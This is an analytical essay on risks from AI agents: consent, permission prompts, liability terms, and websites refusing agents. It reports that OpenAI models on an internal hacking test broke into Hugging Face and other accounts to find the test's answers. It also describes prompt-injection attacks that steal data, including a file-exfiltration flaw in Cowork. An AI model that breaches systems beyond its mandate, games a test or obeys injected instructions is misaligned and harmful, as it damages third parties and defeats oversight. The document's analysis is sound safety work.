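Even if developers respond to such findings by keeping an agent inside the company until they trust it, the agent can still harm third parties. In the summer of 2026, three developers admitted that models they were testing internally had broken into other organisations' systems.

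Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it told the public on 16 July, it suspected an AI agent but didn't know whose. OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to a Reuters report cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had learned only that week who was behind the attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models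 gone rogue*. Until then, it had to investigate without OpenAI's help.

The damage could have been worse, but most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed, Forlini reported. A Hugging Face employee said the agent had only simulated the destructive commands it sent to the company's cloud service. The incident still exposed private systems at Hugging Face and left the company with a large investigation to run. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models for the investigation, but safeguards meant to stop attackers led them to refuse much of the work, so the company switched to an open Chinese model.

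Other organisations learned later that the incident involved them. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into four accounts on four services. It didn't name the services publicly but said it would notify their owners directly. The chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed to Axios that the agent had also used a system belonging to a Modal customer (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*). Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

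Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, but more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to find out what was happening.

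Anthropic's admission about three other organisations came soon afterwards, and in August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Information Age. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told the same publication that these announcements were responsible disclosure but also "highly effective hype marketing". If he is right, the announcements may give a distorted picture of what goes wrong, because a company has more reason to publicise a sophisticated break-in, which can make its model look powerful, than an agent that emailed the wrong customer.

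The breaches show that internal testing can harm third parties too. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and no user had asked for the task. An internal session can be more dangerous than a session with a released product if the developer has weakened the safeguards. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that this was a human decision and objected to the idea that the AI had gone rogue.

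An internal test exposes far fewer people than a release. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 internal sessions, each 100 times as likely to harm an outsider as a session with the public product (both figures are invented). The expected number of harmful incidents is the same as for 100,000 public sessions, which a million users starting one session a day each would reach in less than two and a half hours. This calculation ignores how serious each incident is, and a breach of a platform that thousands of companies share can do far more damage than a cancelled gym booking. Testing internally therefore puts fewer people at risk, but the developer still has to keep the test from affecting the outside world.

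### What the cases cannot show

Reported cases prove that agents can cause these harms, but they can't establish how often it happens. To estimate a rate, someone would need to know how many sessions agents run and what share of the harms becomes public. Nobody has either figure for agents as a whole. If people report k harms from n sessions, and each harm has a probability r of coming to light, the estimated rate of harm is

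k / (r × n).

The rate of harm implied by five reports depends on how many sessions agents ran and what share of harms was reported. If agents ran a billion sessions and half of all harms were reported, the rate would be one harm in 100 million sessions. If they ran a million sessions and only 1% of harms were reported, it would be one in 2,000, which is 50,000 times higher.

The harms that come to light are also unrepresentative. Lemkin and Yue noticed their losses at once and described them on social media. Fortune (2026) wrote that Yue became the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. A shopkeeper who lost 200 emails would not have made the news. Shambaugh learned of the attack on him because the agent posted a link to it. Hugging Face had people who could detect and reconstruct an intrusion. The gym customer may have noticed only a missing place on a list, and the case is public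 only because the man who benefited wrote about it. Harm to third parties is therefore probably less likely to come to light than harm to users.

Published records disagree even about well-known incidents. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) states that Yue lost hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* states that the agent attempted to delete them. Axios wrote that Bird's agent had bumped someone from the class itself, but other reports describe a waiting list. These differences affect any count of harms by type or severity, because an attempted deletion causes the user no loss, while a completed one may be permanent.

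Researchers also can't tell from these incidents whether agents make such harms more common. People, too, delete databases by accident, jump queues and write unfair things about volunteers who reject their work. Researchers would have to compare agents with people doing the same tasks, and a collection of incidents leaves out the many tasks that went well.

The lack of cases from the Anthropic and OpenAI previews is only weak evidence that they were safe. Their agents may have made fewer serious mistakes, but they may also have had too few users for rare faults to appear, or the people affected may never have found out. Both companies provide the models behind their agents and could at least count sessions and complaints. OpenClaw is harder to monitor because it runs on users' own computers with models from different companies, so no single company sees all the sessions.

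## Whether users give informed consent

Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue both chose to give an agent access to data they cared about, but a choice isn't always informed consent. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* takes three conditions for informed consent from the Belmont Report, a US statement of research ethics: information, comprehension and voluntariness. People must get the relevant information in a form they can follow, they must be capable of understanding it, and nobody may put unjustifiable pressure on them to agree. A developer who defends a preview by saying that users accepted the risk needs all three conditions to be met.

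### What developers told users

The four launch posts below all warned of prompt injection and admitted that some risk remained.

| Developer | Launch | Risks named in the post | Advice to users | Attack rates in the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Prompt injection, mistakes, more overall risk than Operator | Weigh the tradeoffs; disconnect apps the task doesn't need | None |
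| Anthropic | Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Deleted files, stolen data, unwanted payments | Start with trusted sites; avoid financial, legal, medical and other sensitive ones | Before and after new defences |
| OpenAI | Agent mode in Atlas, October 2025 | Mistakes, stolen data, attacks that get past the safeguards | Use the agent logged out; monitor what it does | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Deleted files, misread instructions, prompt injection | Give very clear guidance about deletion; take precautions | None |

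Users of Claude for Chrome had the most information about the risks, because Anthropic gave figures, described an attack that had worked and named the kinds of site to avoid.

OpenAI assured users of ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control" and published its figures on resistance to attacks in a separate safety report, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). In tests, the model ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time. It resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts to make it fetch private data and hand it over. The latest version of Operator resisted slightly more of both, at 80% and 75%. The tests left out the monitors, filters and permission prompts around the model, so real attacks would have succeeded less often, but OpenAI didn't say how much less.

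Sam Altman warned users more bluntly than the launch post did. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* (2025) quotes him as saying he would describe the agent to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental", and wouldn't use it for high-stakes purposes or with much personal information "until we have a chance to study and improve it in the wild". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* reports that he also warned that a malicious message could trick an agent with free rein over someone's email. Altman thus told users plainly that OpenAI meant to learn from their use. But the launch post invited them to connect Gmail and have the agent summarise their inbox, which is hard to do without sharing a lot of personal information.

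Before agent mode started, Atlas showed users a warning that "there is always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards", as Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported. A day after the launch, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave more practical advice in a Twitter post, much of which Willison reproduced in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Stuckey called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" and said that asking a logged-in agent to fill a shopping cart is generally safer than asking it to deal with all your email. He also said that the agent would pause if the user left a tab with sensitive information. Willison tried this on GitHub and on a banking site, and the agent carried on both times. One person's trial doesn't prove that the safeguard was generally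 broken, but users who accept a risk because of a safeguard need it to work as described.

Anthropic's launch post for Cowork suggested turning a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses, while its help page advised against giving Cowork access to financial documents. More seriously, the post warned of prompt injection in general but not of a flaw that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated two days after the launch, in which hidden instructions could make Cowork hand over a user's files. The underlying flaw was known before Cowork existed, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported PromptArmor's statement that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw in Claude Code without fixing it. A developer has good reason not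 to disclose an unfixed flaw to attackers, but it can postpone the launch until it has fixed the flaw.

OpenAI later tried to make its warnings more consistent. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for features whose dangers the industry hasn't fully dealt with. In OpenAI's coding tool, the label appears on the settings screen where users grant internet access, next to an explanation of the risks. A warning there is more useful than one in a launch post, but users still can't tell from the word "elevated" how large the risk is.

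### Whether users could estimate the risk

To estimate their own risk, users would need to know how many pages the agent opens, what share of them are malicious, and how often an attack works. They can guess the number of pages, and Anthropic published a test result for how often attacks work, but none of the launch posts gave the share of malicious pages.

That gap makes a large difference. In the earlier example, with 20 pages a day and one malicious page in 100,000, each user has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of a successful attack in a month. If one page in 1,000 is malicious, the chance is about 1 in 15. Both shares are invented, but a careful reader of everything Anthropic had published couldn't have told which was closer to the truth.

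Users can still consent to a risk that nobody can measure if the developer admits that it can't be measured. Altman did so when he wrote that "we don't know exactly what the impacts are going to be". Users could learn from the launch posts what kinds of harm to expect, but not how likely any of them was. Anthropic's omission of a known flaw is harder to excuse, because the company had that information and users didn't.

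### Whether users understand the warnings

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent acts against them. They gave 303 participants an agent to help with ordinary tasks, such as picking the best job candidate. They had rigged the agent in each of nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a CV biased its recommendation, and in another, a malicious email made it steal data and delete the evidence. Participants didn't know the study was about security.

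Only 8.6% of participants, about 26 people, sensed that something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. Yet 75.3% had said they were confident they could spot the risks of AI. IT specialists often did worse than others because they focused on how the agent worked and neglected what it produced. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and made it easy to check what the agent had done.

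The experiment measured whether people can detect an attack, which isn't quite the same as whether they understand that one could happen. An airline passenger can consent to flying without being able to recognise a failing engine. If developers asked users only to accept a risk, low detection rates wouldn't matter much for consent.

But developers also ask users to help control the risk. When Cowork launched, its help page told users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) objected that it wasn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. He had raised the same objection to Claude for Chrome and Atlas, calling security decisions an "unfair burden" on almost any user. The findings of Li and colleagues support him, as does the earlier example of the vendor's email, in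 which the user sees nothing suspicious.

The current version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* still tells users to monitor Claude, but adds that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should instead look for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned. This is more realistic, though users still need to know what normal behaviour looks like.

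Anthropic could reasonably reply that the testers in its first browser pilot had volunteered, and that it had asked for people without sensitive set-ups. Such people probably understood more than the average user and had less to lose. However, the announcement didn't describe any check on what applicants said about themselves, and Anthropic opened the extension to every Max subscriber within three months.

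The reply doesn't apply to the other three launches. OpenAI offered ChatGPT agent to its Pro, Plus and Team subscribers from the start, and Atlas's agent mode to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. Anthropic said Cowork was for "anyone—not just developers". It opened Cowork to Max subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, and four days later to those on the $20 plan.

### Permission prompts as consent to each action

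A permission prompt could make up for weak consent at the start, because it lets the user refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in every case that involved completing a payment.

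*Agentic Literacy Debt*, a 2026 paper on what people need to know to use agents, argues that prompts this specific are not the norm and describes the default on every major platform as a single undifferentiated grant of permission. That description is too sweeping, since users of Claude for Chrome could grant access site by site and users of Cowork choose individual folders. But even these narrower grants are broad, because permission to use a webmail site covers every message in the inbox.

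More specific prompts can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that didn't explain what the action would do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often either problem leads to harm.

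People who answer many prompts also stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The company's programming tool originally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. They rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan simply because they want something different.

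Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall rate may be too low, because Anthropic was arguing that prompts should be replaced and the testers had none of their own data at stake. But the stakes were the same throughout a session, so habit is a likely explanation for the fall.

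Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. A third relied on automated review.

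The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but it blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that reviewed every action by hand. Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. This suggests that prompts work poorly as a form of consent, though people may be more careful with their own money than with a simulated agent's.

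*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to reach the same goal when the user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but a user who objected to the goal may have to refuse several times.

### How often users switch prompts off

Many experienced users stop answering permission prompts. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in early 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, Blockchain News reported. Later figures from the company show that by June, 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive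 sessions began with the checks off.

These figures don't show that users had stopped paying attention. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that manual approval was the default and that part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to suit themselves. People who found the tool unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

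The study also found that only 0.8% of the agents' actions, or eight in every thousand, appeared irreversible, according to Latent Space, a newsletter about AI. A user who skips prompts therefore loses little on most actions, but prompts matter most for the irreversible ones.

Anthropic's answer is to have a classifier review actions in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen the mode themselves, perhaps to suit the work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

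Automated review may thus protect users better than their own approval does. But users no longer agree to each action, because software decides which ones go ahead. A developer can defend automated review as a safety measure, but it can't also treat the actions as approved by the user.

### Whether agreement is voluntary

Members of the first Claude for Chrome pilot joined freely by any ordinary standard. They had applied for a place and could keep using the chatbot without the extension. Users of ChatGPT agent likewise had to select agent mode from a menu.

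Users have less choice when a developer changes a product they already use. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and scheduled the same change for most Claude apps in late October. Users who had never chosen a setting received a notice and could switch back. The company is also merging Cowork with ordinary chat, so people who subscribed to a chatbot will find an agent in the same place.

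Some changes alter the risk that users accepted. When Willison tried Cowork in January 2026, its tasks ran locally on his computer, according to the app. New desktop tasks on the individual plans now run on Anthropic's servers, which process any local files that Claude opens. This keeps Claude's code away from the user's computer and network, but someone who chose Cowork because it worked locally would have reason to reconsider. A developer would need to ask for consent again after such a change, because a user who missed the notice and said nothing hasn't agreed to it.

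Employees may have the least choice. Garner Health, a US company, made automated review the default for all 550 employees. Employees may be able to object to a tool, but they can lose time or their manager's goodwill if they refuse to use it. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals at work may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference.

This kind of pressure matters more when the agent exposes an employee's own messages, or when the employee gets the blame, than when the employer bears the loss. If an agent deletes a company's files, the loss falls on the company, which chose the tool and had the chance to assess it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation and the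 authority to act. An employee who approves an agent's actions may have none of these if a manager chose the agent and its settings.

### Why a user's consent doesn't cover third parties

Suppose a user meets every condition for informed consent: she has read the safety report, understands prompt injection, has freely chosen to use the agent and checks each prompt. She can accept the risk that an attacker will read her own messages, but she can't accept it for the people who wrote to her, because they would bear the loss and haven't authorized her to decide for them.

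People sometimes consent on behalf of others. A parent can agree to a child's treatment, and a company's managers can accept risks to its data. In these cases, a recognised relationship gives one person the authority to decide and usually a duty to protect the other's interests. An agent's user has no such relationship with a restaurant where the agent makes a booking, or with the gym customer whose waiting-list place Andrew Bird's agent cancelled.

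Correspondents agree in advance to only some of the ways a recipient might handle their messages. People who send an email know that an assistant may read it or that a spam filter will scan it, and they may also expect an agent to sort the inbox. They would hardly expect an agent that a stranger can instruct to forward confidential messages, particularly if they have never heard of such agents. The user could ask a few close colleagues for permission, but she couldn't realistically ask everyone who has ever written to her.

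Better warnings to users don't solve this problem. Suppose a task saves the user $50 worth of time but carries an expected loss of $5 for her and $100 for her correspondents (all three figures are invented). If she considers only her own interests, she will go ahead, and the better she understands her own risk, the more confident she will be. Yet the task leaves her and her correspondents $55 worse off in total. She can reduce her own expected loss by keeping backups or using a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to her bank, but neither precaution protects the correspondents whose messages the agent can still read.

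## What the terms of service make users accept

A contract can bind a user who never gave informed consent. Courts generally ask only whether she had a fair chance to see the terms and did something to accept them, such as clicking a button. Some terms are hard to comply with. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, requires a user to guarantee that she has every permission Claude needs to act for her. If that includes permission from everyone whose messages the agent will read, few users who give it access to their email can truthfully make that guarantee.

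### The main clauses

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set general limits on what the company owes consumers, and its *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features, including betas and agents. Businesses that buy Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and a beta clause in its *Service Specific Terms*. Under all these contracts, the product is supplied "as is", meaning the developer doesn't promise it will work properly. Most also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses.

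| Contract | Version | Special terms for betas | Who is responsible for the agent's actions | Cap on what the developer pays | Indemnity the customer owes | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | 1 January 2026; service terms 13 November 2026 | "As is", no indemnity from OpenAI | User | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Businesses only | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out; no class actions |
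| Anthropic, consumers outside Europe | 8 October 2025 | No separate limits | User | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | All users, for almost any claim related to their use | Courts in San Francisco |
| Anthropic, consumers in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland | 28 September 2025 | No separate limits | User | €100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, except where the law forbids a limit | No general indemnity | Irish courts or the consumer's local courts |
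| Anthropic, commercial customers | 17 June 2025 | "As is", no indemnity from Anthropic; cap of $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | Customer, for all activity under its account | 12 months' fees | Claims about its inputs or prohibited uses | Arbitration; no class actions |

Google's general terms, dated 22 May 2024, also supply Gemini "as is" and cap the company's liability at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, according to the Loyal Agents project. The project compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. It found that all four left most of the risk with the user, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference.

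The preview label changes little for consumers. Anthropic's terms of October 2025 were still in force a year later, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Claude in Chrome therefore went from research preview to beta to general availability with almost no change in what Anthropic would owe a subscriber if it went wrong. OpenAI's beta clause withholds indemnities, but its consumer terms don't offer them anyway.

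A company that pays Anthropic $500,000 a year could ordinarily recover up to $500,000, but only up to $1,000 for a beta feature. For beta features, the company also loses Anthropic's promise to defend it against claims that Claude's output infringes someone's intellectual property.

According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added its clause on agents on 30 September 2026. Users must now set suitable limits and review the agent's actions and communications. But users who close their computers while OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working can review many actions only afterwards. Anthropic similarly tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, but confirming it helps little once the agent has placed an order.

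### An order for 100 items instead of 10

Suppose a user asks her agent to order ten printed T-shirts at $30 each, and it orders 100. The bill is $3,000 instead of $300. The seller has already printed the shirts and refuses to take them back. (Consumers in the EU and UK can cancel most online orders within 14 days, but usually not orders for goods made to their specification.)

If a user asks an agent to buy ten shirts and it orders 100, she will probably have to pay the seller, although the law isn't settled. In June 2026 the law firm FKKS explained how US courts might apply the ordinary rules on human agents to such cases. The user gave the agent actual authority to buy only ten shirts, but she may still owe the full amount if her setup gave the seller good reason to believe the order was authorised, for example because it came from her account with her saved card. She may also owe it if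 she knowingly keeps the benefit of the order, for example by giving the spare shirts away.

She might then ask her bank to reverse the payment. OpenAI tells users to report errors promptly to their bank or payment provider, but the bank may answer that she gave the agent her card. ConductAtlas found no clear division of liability among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer for unwanted purchases. If the bank reverses the payment, it will normally take the money back from the seller, who is left with 90 shirts it cannot sell to anyone else.

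If neither the seller nor the bank helps, she can turn to the developer for the $2,700 she didn't mean to spend. Even if the developer pays as much as its cap allows, she still bears most of the loss:

| Fees paid before the mistake | Loss left with an Anthropic user | Loss left with an OpenAI user | Loss left with a Google user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 in total, by a new subscriber | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,500 |
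| $20 a month for a year | $2,580 | $2,460 | $2,460 |
| $100 a month for a year | $2,100 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

She may well recover nothing. A cap only limits how much she could recover if her claim succeeded. Anthropic excludes liability for all damages, direct and indirect, so its cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion. OpenAI excludes indirect losses and caps the rest, but she would still have to show that the company broke a promise or a legal duty. The "as is" clause removes most of the promises she could rely on, and the agent clause makes the order her responsibility.

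Few lawyers would take a case worth $2,700 on its own, so it matters whether users can sue together. OpenAI's terms forbid class actions by users who didn't opt out of arbitration in time. They may also forbid them for users who did, because the class waiver is a separate clause. The terms allow individual claims in small claims court. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration body handles them in batches of up to 50. Anthropic's consumer terms contain neither an arbitration clause nor a ban on class actions, but they require a user in Melbourne to go to court in San Francisco.

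### Why the terms do not bind third parties

A contract binds people because they agreed to it, so it can't take rights away from someone who didn't. It can benefit an outsider, and Anthropic and OpenAI both extend their liability limits to their suppliers. But if the agent forwards a correspondent's confidential email to a stranger, the user's acceptance of an "as is" clause doesn't remove any claim the correspondent has against the developer. Whether that claim is good depends on the law of negligence and product liability. FKKS similarly notes that contracts between businesses and AI vendors don't bind consumers or regulators.

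An indemnity, by contrast, leaves the stranger's claim intact and passes the cost back to the user. Suppose the bank reverses the T-shirt payment, the seller successfully sues Anthropic for $2,700, and Anthropic spends $20,000 on lawyers. Its consumer indemnity covers losses related to the user's use of the service, including reasonable legal fees, so on paper she owes the company $22,700. Her indemnity has no cap, whereas if she had paid Anthropic $20 a month and tried to recover her own loss, its liability would have been capped at $120.

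Anthropic might not be able to collect from the subscriber. California courts usually require explicit wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence, and this clause doesn't mention Anthropic's negligence. Pursuing a subscriber for such a sum would also be bad publicity. Either way, the seller is better off being able to sue a wealthy company than having to find the user, who may have no money.

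Anthropic's commercial customers owe a much narrower indemnity, which covers only claims about their inputs and prohibited uses. A company with its own lawyers therefore accepts less of this risk than an individual paying $20 a month. OpenAI, by contrast, asks only businesses and organisations for an indemnity. TechRadar's *Your brilliant ChatGPT idea could leave you with an eye-watering legal bill* reported that OpenAI's earlier terms required one from every user. A developer can evidently drop this clause for consumers and still offer them agents.

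The user may have to indemnify the shop too. Instacart's indemnity clause, as quoted by ConductAtlas, covers access by AI agents that the customer enables.

### Legal limits on disclaimers

European consumers give up less. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses a similar test. It also stops businesses from excluding their duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, or their liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

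Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the EEA and Switzerland preserve the consumer's right to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. Anthropic's €100 liability cap doesn't apply where the law forbids a limit. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care and acknowledges that EEA consumers have a legal guarantee.

If an agent misreads "10" as "100" and orders 90 T-shirts too many, a European user could argue that the agent isn't of satisfactory quality. Anthropic's European terms exclude losses that weren't foreseeable, but the company would struggle to use that defence, since it named unwanted payments as a risk when it launched its browser extension. The same warning could also help Anthropic, because a court may expect less of a product described as experimental. The preview label could therefore matter more under European law than in the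 contracts.

US law gives consumers less specific protection. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. Under California law, which governs both companies' US terms, this requires some unfairness in how the contract was made, such as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a term that is itself unreasonably one-sided. A court needs less of one kind of unfairness when there is more of the other. Standard online terms usually show some of the first kind, but US courts regularly enforce liability caps in software contracts. An uncapped indemnity from a consumer looks more vulnerable than the cap. California courts also refuse to enforce clauses that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm.

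Both companies say that their exclusions apply only as far as the law permits, so a user can't tell from the contract alone which of these limits apply. She would need a lawyer to tell her which rights she still has, and people who don't consult one may assume they have no claim.

Courts may also reject the argument behind the disclaimers, that users know AI makes mistakes and can check for themselves. *AI and Liability*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 despite this defence. The court treated the summaries as Google's own expression. The defence is particularly weak when the error harms someone other than the user. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing over a Google summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender, and readers' ability to check the claim does little to protect his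 reputation.

The ruling doesn't settle who must pay for the T-shirts. It concerned text that Google published, whereas the agent placed the order at a user's request, under a contract that made her responsible for it. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. That principle would make an airline responsible for a discount its chatbot promised, but a court could also decide that the T-shirt buyer deployed her own agent and must pay for its mistake.

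### Whether the disclaimers are justified

Disclaimers make it easier for developers to offer low prices. Anthropic tells consumers that it wouldn't offer the service on these terms without its liability limits. If one session in 10,000 ended in a $2,700 mistake and each subscriber ran 30 sessions a month (both rates are invented), the expected loss would be $8.10 per subscriber per month. If the developer had to cover that loss, a $20 subscription might rise to about $28, even for people who never let the agent buy anything. Some of them would reasonably prefer to pay less and accept the risk.

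Users also control part of the risk, because they decide which accounts to connect and how carefully to word a request. Someone who knew the developer would pay for every mistake might take less care. An "as is" clause is also accurate, since no developer can yet guarantee that an agent won't make mistakes. But Anthropic and OpenAI also apply it to finished products, so it doesn't help users tell an experiment from a mature service.

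The objection is that disclaimers reward developers for spending too little on safety. In the same example, suppose the developer could halve the number of mistakes for $1 per subscriber per month. Users would save $4.05, so the improvement is worth making. But a developer that has disclaimed the losses pays the dollar and benefits only if the improvement attracts customers or protects its reputation. Customers can't easily reward the improvement without reliable error rates to compare.

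Schneier makes the related argument that if a company is liable for its employees' mistakes but not for its AI's, it has a reason to replace employees with AI even where the AI is less reliable.

Concern for their reputation gives developers some reason to prevent harm even when their contracts limit liability. Anthropic sharply reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent while its contract limited most subscribers' claims to a few hundred dollars. But reputation gives developers much less reason to prevent harm that third parties never connect with an agent. The argument that limiting liability keeps prices down is also weaker for such harm, because third parties bear the loss without getting the discount.

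## Whether websites and recipients can refuse agents

Third parties could avoid these losses if they could keep agents out. Website operators can try to block agents in several ways, but an agent that looks like an ordinary browser gets past nearly all of them. People who receive an email or a call from an agent can usually refuse it only after it has arrived.

### How a site can say no

| Method | How it works | Why it fails if the agent looks like an ordinary browser |
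|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The site forbids agents or sets conditions for them | The site can't enforce the rule against visits it doesn't recognise |
| robots.txt | A public file lists the pages that software should leave alone | Ordinary browsers don't consult the file, and nothing forces an agent to obey it |
| Blocking by name | The site turns away browsers according to the user-agent string, a line of text in which each browser names itself | The agent sends the name of a common browser |
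| Login | Only people with an account can enter | The agent works in the user's logged-in session |
| Demand letter | The site tells the developer to stop | The site must first work out whose agent it is, and the developer may ignore the letter |

Some automated visitors obey robots.txt, a file websites can use to refuse them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*, these include ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, which fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot to look at it. Google's equivalent, which Google's *Changelog* dates to March 2026, does not obey the file.

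The user-agent string was unreliable long before AI agents existed. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a blogger who used to work at the browser maker Mozilla, explains that Chrome's string contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari". Many sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers imitate each other. Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers, often send Chrome's string.

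A site can look for subtler differences between agent and human traffic, which takes skilled engineers. It can also make visitors solve puzzles to prove that they are human, but then every customer has to solve them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon tried most of these methods against the AI search company Perplexity. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was buying goods for its subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that it managed itself. Amazon objected, and Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled terms.

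In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant, to subscribers paying $200 a month. The Assistant could shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon had refused permission before the launch. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Comet sent Chrome's string instead.

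Amazon's engineers found another way to recognise Comet and blocked it on 19 August. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, but Perplexity made Comet free for everyone on 2 October. Amazon sent a formal demand on 31 October and sued four days later.

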